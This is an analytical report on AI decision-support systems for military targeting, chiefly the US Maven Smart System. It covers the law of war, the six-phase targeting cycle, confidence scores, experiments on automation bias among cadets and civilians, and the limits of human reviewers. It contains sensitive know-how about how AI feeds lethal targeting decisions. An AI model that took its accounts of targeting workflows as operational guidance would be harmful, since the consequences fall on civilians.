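# Human-machine teaming with AI targeting systems: training, procedures and accountability

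## What is an AI decision support system for targeting, and what do people do with it?

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, wargaming and deciding what to attack. For targeting, the software identifies vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone pictures, links them to other intelligence, ranks the possible targets and proposes weapons. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform, which the American data company Palantir builds. Ukraine has a system called Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's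 Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The two most important roles are the operator and the approving commander. The operator is the analyst or targeting officer who works with the system and passes its output on. The approving commander is the officer with authority to put a target on a strike list or order the strike. Military lawyers advise both. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, gave the official view in a March 2026 post reproduced by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also praised AI tools for turning hours or days of work into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the value of the human decision then depends on what the person knows about the system and how much time they have to examine its output. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 made this a public question.

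### Advice and attack

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI (some writers count landmines). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these weapons with AI decision support systems (AI-DSS). They find it most useful to distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by an AI-DSS harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore try to limit the target types, area and running time in advance, or give a supervisor a way to stop the weapon. The safety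 of an AI-DSS depends on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore a bad output.

In practice, it can be hard to separate systems that support a person's decision to fire from systems that fire by themselves. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. It uses the same hardware in manual mode, where the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and in automatic mode, where the system fires by itself.

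Advisory software can also become nearly automatic in practice, without anyone changing a setting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how Maven can send the target data and the fire order straight to artillery units once a user approves a target. A user who studies the evidence before approving is treating the software's output as advice, but one who approves every target after a glance exercises about as much judgement as the Patriot's automatic mode allows. Blanchard and Bruun call this second user a "passive approver".

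### Three legal duties

Whoever plans or approves a strike has duties under international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main ones. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but it accepts the substance of the three duties below as binding customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A warehouse that held missile parts last year but now holds only flour for the town is, on those facts, a civilian object.

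The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty gives no formula for the comparison. The rule concerns what people could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Feasible precautions are all the practicable steps to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. Attackers must check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

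All three depend on the information that people have in front of them, and an AI-DSS selects and arranges much of that information.

### One warehouse, six phases

The targeting cycle is the military process of setting objectives, developing, vetting and approving targets, striking them, and assessing the results. The US joint doctrine manual, Joint Publication 3-60, divides it into six phases. Real staffs run several phases at once and return to earlier ones, but the hypothetical case here follows them in sequence to show who does what. Suppose a two-storey warehouse stands beside a rail yard in an enemy country, and an intelligence database lists it as a depot for missile parts.

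In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and guidance, such as stopping missile launches from the region within a week. Lawyers help write the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force. Software contributes little in this phase beyond wargaming. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support for setting objectives at this level more an aspiration than a reality.

The software does much more in phase two, target development and prioritisation. A detection program marks six lorries in a satellite picture of the yard. Another program links the picture to the database entry and to a month of intercepted radio traffic, flags the warehouse as a possible target and ranks it among several hundred others. The operator then has to find out how old the database entry is, look at earlier pictures, consider what else would explain the lorries, and check whether the warehouse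 or a neighbouring building is on the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals. US doctrine adds two checks by other people. In vetting, intelligence analysts judge whether the information about the target is accurate. In validation, staff and lawyers judge whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A target that passes both checks can go onto a prioritised list, which the commander or a delegate approves.

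Staff next analyse capabilities, which means working out which weapon would have the desired effect. Software can calculate what it would take to bring the building down, how far the blast would reach and how many people are likely to be within that radius. Specialists have to check the inputs, since the population figure for the flats across the road may be out of date or may be right only at night. The lawyer asks whether using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour would spare people. Vendors have also offered language models for this job. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, and cite a news story whose headline described its advice on airstrikes as "worthless".

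The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes demonstrations in which the user compares available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. Such software can also draft a strike package, the set of aircraft, weapons, supporting units and timings for one attack. The approving commander hears the lawyer's advice, weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and then approves the strike, refuses it or sends the file back with questions. No program can make that judgement for the commander, though a high rank on the screen may well influence it.

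Mission planning and execution come fifth. For aircraft, the staff produces an air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the normal lead time at 72 hours and think an AI-DSS could shorten it greatly, partly by filling in the long, rigidly formatted orders. Before a weapon is released, the crew and the controllers check the target again. If people are queuing outside the warehouse, somebody has to stop the attack. Targets that appear without warning go through a faster "dynamic" version of the process, which leaves the least time for checking.

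In the last phase, assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike. Analysts decide whether the strike worked and whether it hurt civilians, and they correct the records. If the warehouse held flour and nobody corrects the database, the system will keep generating targets from similar entries from the same source.

Maven puts most of this on one screen. In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, took an audience from detection to strike with the words "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow and tedious, but it gave several people a chance to notice that something was wrong, though they may not have done so.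 A force that removes these hand-overs has to decide which of those chances to deliberately restore.

### What happens inside the software

Maven draws its data from drone video, satellite photographs, radar, intercepted signals and documents, along with the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, used 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably.

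A computer vision program does the first sorting of the images. Developers train it on many images in which people have labelled the lorries, aircraft and launchers, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. In a new image, the program marks and labels each object it finds. Maven's display shows each of these objects inside a yellow box, and a person reviews the label. Such a program can do well at recognising shapes that are visible from above, but it cannot detect what is under a roof.

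Information about a building's function usually comes from a separate source, often a database of known sites in which an analyst once entered coordinates and a function. These records can be wrong even when no AI is involved. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American officers had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong location, while their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Combining sources on a single map saves a lot of work, but it can make this kind of error harder to see. A ten-year-old database entry may appear beside a ten-minute-old photograph, and unless the display shows their dates, the operator has no reason to treat them differently.

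Since about 2024, these systems have also included large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks. According to CSIS, users can ask the system questions in ordinary language, have it analyse documents they upload, and build assistants for particular jobs. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. This kind of output can take longer to check than a computer-vision box around a lorry, which an operator can compare with the picture in a second or two. A paragraph about enemy intent may rest on dozens of reports, and language models sometimes produce plausible statements that none of their sources support,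 so checking the paragraph means going back to the reports.

The models also change. After a contract dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers. By September 2026, Maven users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to the Pentagon technology chief, Emil Michael. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that users liked ChatGPT better than Anthropic's Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael did not compare the models' accuracy. An operator who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes would have had to learn this again for the new models.

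### What a confidence score means

Detection programs commonly attach a number to each label, between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The program calculates this number from the picture, and roughly speaking it is high when the picture resembles the training examples for that label. Engineers call it a confidence score, which is an unfortunate name because the program has no view of its own about the target.

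If developers have tested and adjusted the scores well, about 90 in 100 detections that score 0.9 are correct. But this holds only for pictures like those in the test. Different terrain, dust, camouflage or a new camera can make detections less accurate while their scores stay high. Blanchard and Bruun list such changes of task or environment among the known weaknesses of military AI, and add that its failures can be "barely imperceptible" to the user.

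The share of a program's flags that are correct also depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a program that flags buildings in military use catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other buildings (the figures here are invented). In a garrison district where 2,000 of 10,000 buildings are military, it produces 1,800 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 96 percent of its flags are right. In a city where only 50 of 10,000 are military, it produces 45 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so fewer than a third are right. An operator who learned to rely on the program in the garrison district would be badly misled by the same program in the city.

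A score also covers only part of what the commander must decide. A 0.95 for "lorry" is good evidence of a lorry, but the commander also needs to know that the lorry is military, that it serves this warehouse and that the warehouse still holds missile parts. If each of these has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Even with a perfect score for "missile depot", the commander would still have to judge whether an attack was proportionate.

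### Relying on the system too much or too little

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software so that each can correct the other. For example, a program might watch a rail yard all night while an analyst works out what the lorries there are carrying. This counts as teaming if the analyst can reject what the program finds and the program can find things the analyst missed. If the analyst has neither the time nor the information to disagree, the program can correct the analyst but not the other way round.

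Automation bias is relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, the operator sees the warehouse at the top of the list, assumes that the ranking reflects evidence somebody has checked, and doesn't check the date of the database entry. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can reduce a reviewer to a rubber stamp, and note that misleading output may stem from design choices as well as technical faults. Experiments have produced both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's output even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Algorithm aversion can also kill people, for instance if an officer who distrusts the software ignores a correct warning that families have moved in next door.

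Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how accurate the system is on the task at hand. Suppose tests show that a system is right about lorries 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time through haze, and right about what a building is for 60% of the time. A well-calibrated operator would rely on the first, double-check the second and treat the third as little more than a lead. A single level of trust for all three would be wrong for at least two of them. The operator also needs to have these figures for the local conditions.

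### Why armed forces want these systems

The first reason is the volume of data. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the firm's images, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the programme from which the platform grew, recalled that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

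CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley later spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel, and planners may prepare targets long before a war, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target.

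Armies also hope to save staff. In an exercise, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison is the most quoted in the field, but it needs caution because it is between an exercise and a war and doesn't include an error rate. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers.

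The claim that these systems are consistent is more modest and easier to believe. Stanley said of the project's early days that people who watched a screen for 16 hours got tired and missed things, whereas a program applies the same calculation at any hour.

AI could also protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that it could improve estimates of civilian harm, for example by mapping power and water systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that American staffs have built target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Different headquarters hold different versions, and an error between versions can put civilians or friendly troops at risk. A single shared record would remove some of that danger. The older methods also killed the wrong people, as in Belgrade and in the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what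 commanders do with the time they save. They can spend an extra hour checking the warehouse again or working on another target, and when officials praise Maven's part in the Iran war, they tend to cite the number of targets.

### Adoption by late 2026

Maven has spread quickly. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test went poorly. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol, whom Harper quotes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for a region or function, was using it. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reported that authorised Marines at all levels have been able to get accounts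 since 1 October. Not all of these people choose targets, since the platform also handles logistics and troop records. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported the Pentagon AI chief's estimate that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

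Its formal status is less settled. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. Besides steadier money, Feinberg expected the change to bring rigorous testing standards and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". (An earlier program of record, called simply Maven, dates from 2023, when Project Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as DefenseScoop (2026) noted from a Palantir press release. It supplied AI and infrastructure, and Feinberg's order concerns the Smart System.)

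In August, weeks before the deadline, a Pentagon official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since that it met the deadline. Public information may be getting scarcer. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven, has become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts urged it to publish the kind of information it supplied under its old name (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

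## How often do people follow wrong advice from a targeting aid, or reject right advice?

Both kinds of mistake have killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automatic identification and partly to crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

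Accidents cannot show how often people make these mistakes, because nobody records the occasions when a crew was right to overrule the machine or right not to intervene. To measure the rate, researchers have to know whether the advice is right or wrong, give it to many people, and count how often they follow or reject it. Very few researchers have done this with soldiers. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

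### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The experiment began as a survey of the general public. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American political scientists, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The journal version appeared in 2024. Participants looked at a picture of a military aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

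Participants started with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, in which they had ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" offered its own identification, and they could then keep or change their first answer.

The survey randomly assigned each round to one of nine conditions. Eight of them covered every combination of three factors: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the survey described it as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through them, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

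Half of the eight combinations contained wrong advice, so the adviser was right only about half the time, even when it was described as well tested. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they reasonably gave more weight to the adviser with the better description. But no army would knowingly field an aid this inaccurate, and people might treat an accurate one quite differently. The percentages from this experiment are therefore poor estimates of how often people in a real targeting cell would follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The comparisons between groups of people are more useful.

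Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They scored each participant's background from 0 to 1, using two quiz questions, questions about what the person had heard or read about AI, and questions about programming and everyday use. In their statistical model, people with no background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to defer to it than no introduction would.

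The rise in this curve is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients give 16 percent only for someone with a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. Just 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on both quiz questions. The curve also shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong, and switching includes correcting a mistake after good advice. Another result suggests that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

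### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to cadets there, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets through a compulsory international relations course, offering a little extra credit for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

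They could see reasons for either result. Officers who expect fast, automated battles might hand decisions to software, especially if they lack the technical background to see its limits. But West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and some AI, and they have a strong reason to learn to use such tools properly because they may depend on them in combat.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice by looking. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. Following right advice was "correct use", and rejecting wrong advice was "correct reject". "Following" meant changing one's answer to match the adviser's.

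| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (raw) | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
| Rejected right advice (raw) | 44.4% (229 of 516 trials) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592 trials) |
| Probability of following wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (95% interval 15.0 to 21.3) |

The adjusted figures come from a regression that controls for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. They are double the raw rates mainly because the two calculations divide by different numbers of trials. The adjustments contributed little to the difference.

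The counts make it fairly clear that the raw figure of 3.9 percent has all the AI trials in its denominator, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow, though the paper does not say so. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which should give about 524 AI trials. The paper reports 516. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice, 870 of them across both groups. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8 percent, and dividing the public's 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0 percent, both very close to the adjusted figures.

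When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about one time in twelve, and civilians more than one time in six. These rates may understate how persuasive wrong advice is, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, then 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down right advice almost nine times in ten. That rate is hard to believe because the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so most of the time they would not have needed correcting. Most likely, the count includes trials in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. According to the paper, the cases were selected because the advice contradicted the first answer,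 but the totals are too large for that.

If this is what happened, the 44 and 45 percent figures mostly count people agreeing with the AI, so they don't measure how likely an officer is to ignore a correct warning. They would also no longer support the paper's conclusions that people reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice, and that cadets are no better than civilians in this respect. Kahn and colleagues do caution that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. They could get a usable rate by counting only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and they presumably have the data to do so.

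### Did training make the difference?

The gap in following wrong advice looks real because it is large, remains after the adjustments, and does not depend on the choice of denominator. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI probably explain it, though they say they cannot prove this.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public (11.7 against 11.4 percent). Cadets also had a lower opinion of AI in general. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points among the public.

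But West Point selects its students rather than taking them at random, and the two groups differed in many ways besides their training. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians, and 59 percent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been keener than the rest. Identifying enemy aircraft is also close to a cadet's future job, but it would be a strange task for a 22-year-old member of an online panel.

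The surveys also took place three years apart. In between, many people used a chatbot for the first time and learned that fluent software can be wrong. The paper argues that the average person's understanding had not changed much by 2025 and that the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology. The second point is fair for recognising an aircraft's tail, but less convincing for deciding whether to believe an algorithm, which is what the experiment measured.

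The practice scores may matter most. Cadets got 77 percent right, while civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept help from an adviser with "extensive testing and training", so calling that a bias seems harsh. In the original survey, too, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right.

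The regression addresses this objection by adjusting for the practice score. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than those of civilians with the same score, age, sex and attitudes. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference.

The same regression weakens the training explanation. If cadets did better because they knew more about AI, people with more background in AI should have made fewer errors, but neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. Being a cadet did, and the reason could be military training in general, selection, motivation or reluctance to change an answer. Reluctance deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because a participant who never switches cannot make the error that the study counted, and cadets switched much less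 than civilians overall. (The paper gives two sets of overall rates, 14 against 23 percent and 6.5 against 11.6 percent, without reconciling them.) An officer who was reluctant to switch would do well on this test but badly when the software was right, and the figures for rejecting right advice are too doubtful to rule that out.

Training may still work, but finding out whether it works for officers would require training a random half of a class and then testing everyone.

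### Missing warnings and reliable machines

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The aircraft experiment could detect only errors of commission. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the experiment could not show whether the lack of advice made them less careful.

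This is a large gap for targeting. An operator may see a warehouse on the screen with no warning beside it and never ask whether anyone lives upstairs. The operator has not followed wrong advice, because the software showed no advice about residents. A force could therefore train its people to question every recommendation and still kill civilians this way.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people consistently made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is because an operator who has checked 200 flags and found them all correct learns to see checking as a waste of time, and only glances at the next one.

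A more reliable aid may well lead to fewer mistakes in total, even though the person reviewing its advice catches a smaller share of those that remain, so the lower catch rate is not a reason for armies to prefer worse software. It is also rational to check a very accurate system less often, since calibrated trust requires more reliance as accuracy improves. But an organisation makes a mistake if it counts the reviewer as a full safeguard while fielding a system so reliable that the reviewer has stopped checking. The aircraft experiment did not test how reliability affects checking, because its advisers were all equally unreliable.

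### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets are years away from approving strikes, and the only evidence so far on officers closer to that job comes from surveys of their attitudes. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged between 36 and 55. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Every officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios varied nine things:

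- whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose
- its precision
- how much control people kept
- civilian casualties
- friendly casualties avoided
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other countries had it

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased officers' trust by 0.11, a little under half a step on the five-point scale. Officers trusted AI for intelligence collection 0.07 more than AI for strikes, and one wrote of trusting it more "for operations other than strikes". They also preferred systems that left people some control and were under international regulation. Lushenko had expected the preference for international rules, partly because such rules might spread the responsibility for civilian deaths, but the ratings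 cannot show whether any officer had this in mind.

These officers seem unlikely to defer to a machine without thinking, and Lushenko presents the results as evidence against the view that the military would. *Trust but verify* (2024), an earlier commentary by Lushenko, made the stronger claim that service members overall question the merits of human-machine teaming. Yet the average trust in AI for intelligence collection was 0.68, between neutral and trusting.

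It is hard to infer behaviour from these attitudes, because someone who answers a survey cautiously may still accept a recommendation carelessly. The officers rated a system from a short description that stated its precision and casualties. In a headquarters, nobody supplies those facts with each recommendation. The scenario also describes the system only as a technology that troops use in battle, which could mean a drone or a program that ranks targets. In the aircraft experiment, people's stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice.

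### The Air Force's 97 percent

The most widely quoted numbers on people and military AI come from the US Air Force. Since 2025 it has run experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software companies work with officers who direct air operations. After the first experiment, its organisers said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Henley works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the experiments, so this is the Air Force's own account.

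The second experiment dealt with matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's September 2025 release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the machines were about as accurate as people. It also reported more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, and a 70 percent validity rate for one tool. Nobody can read 300 solutions per problem in a hurry, so if three in ten are invalid, a lot depends on how someone filters them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported soon afterwards that the algorithms had still proposed some bad or nonsensical options.

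Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (January 2026) that people in the third experiment, held in September 2025, took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 percent were "viable and tactically valid". The machines took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best machine's courses of action were viable and valid.

A course of action is a plan. The participants had to work out, for instance, how to get a bomber to its target with the right refuelling and jamming support, where to send aircraft after an attack on their home base, or how to protect a drifting Navy ship. Nobody tested whether a person or a program could tell a missile depot from a flour warehouse, and a tactically valid plan can still bomb the wrong building.

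Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) says that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but Henley's release does not identify the judges or give their criteria or the number of plans. It would help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from machines, because the Air Force wants the technology to succeed.

In an interview with Breaking Defense, Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, described limits that the headline figures don't show. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the scenarios also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Unlike the software, people under stress forgot the 20 or so pages of background that both had received.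 The company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its program could process them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The comparison also sets the best machine against the typical human. Seven teams brought tools, and the release gives no validity figure for the other six. The best human crew presumably did better than 48 percent. Software that can produce sound plans in a minute, even from carefully prepared data, would still be very useful to a tired staff. But the figures have already changed a lot in retelling. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* (Feffer, 2026), a column about the Iran war, describes the experiment as a "targeting exercise" that took place in January and in which AI was over 100 times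 faster, whereas the Air Force had said up to 90 percent faster.

DASH's 97 and 48 percent figures compare machines with people. DASH has published no figure for people working with the machines, or for how often an officer spotted a bad machine plan or spoiled a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human overseers miss errors and sometimes add their own. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. If that held for air planning, an officer who edited the best tool's plans might lower its 97 percent score.

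One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. That trust is sensible if she went on to fix the remaining 20%, but it can also lead people to stop checking. The published results don't show whether she kept checking.

The July 2026 experiment came closer to the right design. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew worked through scenarios with and without the companies' tools, while software recorded how each run went. Comparing those runs could show whether the tools make a crew more accurate as well as faster. The release says a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but it gives no accuracy figures.

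## When can a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

There seems to be no published figure for how many wrong targets a reviewer stops in a real headquarters, but simple arithmetic can show how much a human check could achieve, and under what conditions. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note on AI in targeting, observes that people often regard errors in an AI decision-support system as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them. A reviewer's ability to correct them depends on how many recommendations are wrong, how long the reviewer has for each one, and whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

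### Why half the alerts can be wrong

The invented detector from the garrison and city example finds 90 percent of military sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian ones. If it searches 10,000 sites, of which 1 in 100 is military, it flags 90 of the 100 military sites and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. So 90 of its 189 alerts are right, or about 48 percent.

The 1 percent false alarm rate is a share of the civilian sites, which outnumber the military ones 99 to 1. Only about half of the alerts are therefore right, though someone who hears "1 percent false alarms" may assume that 99 percent are. Finding every military site would hardly help, since 100 of the detector's 199 alerts would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help far more, because about 90 percent of the alerts would then be right.

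A reviewer who stopped 80 percent of the wrong alerts and approved all the right ones would leave about 20 civilian sites on a list of 110. Even 80 percent may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. Reviewers with those rates would leave 55 civilian sites on a list of 136. Judging a lesson is a very different task from identifying a missile depot, so the study is only a reason not to assume a high catch rate.

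A force would normally combine several sources before putting a site on a list, which should make errors much rarer. But people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that people could tell the objects apart about as well when they were rare, but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts.

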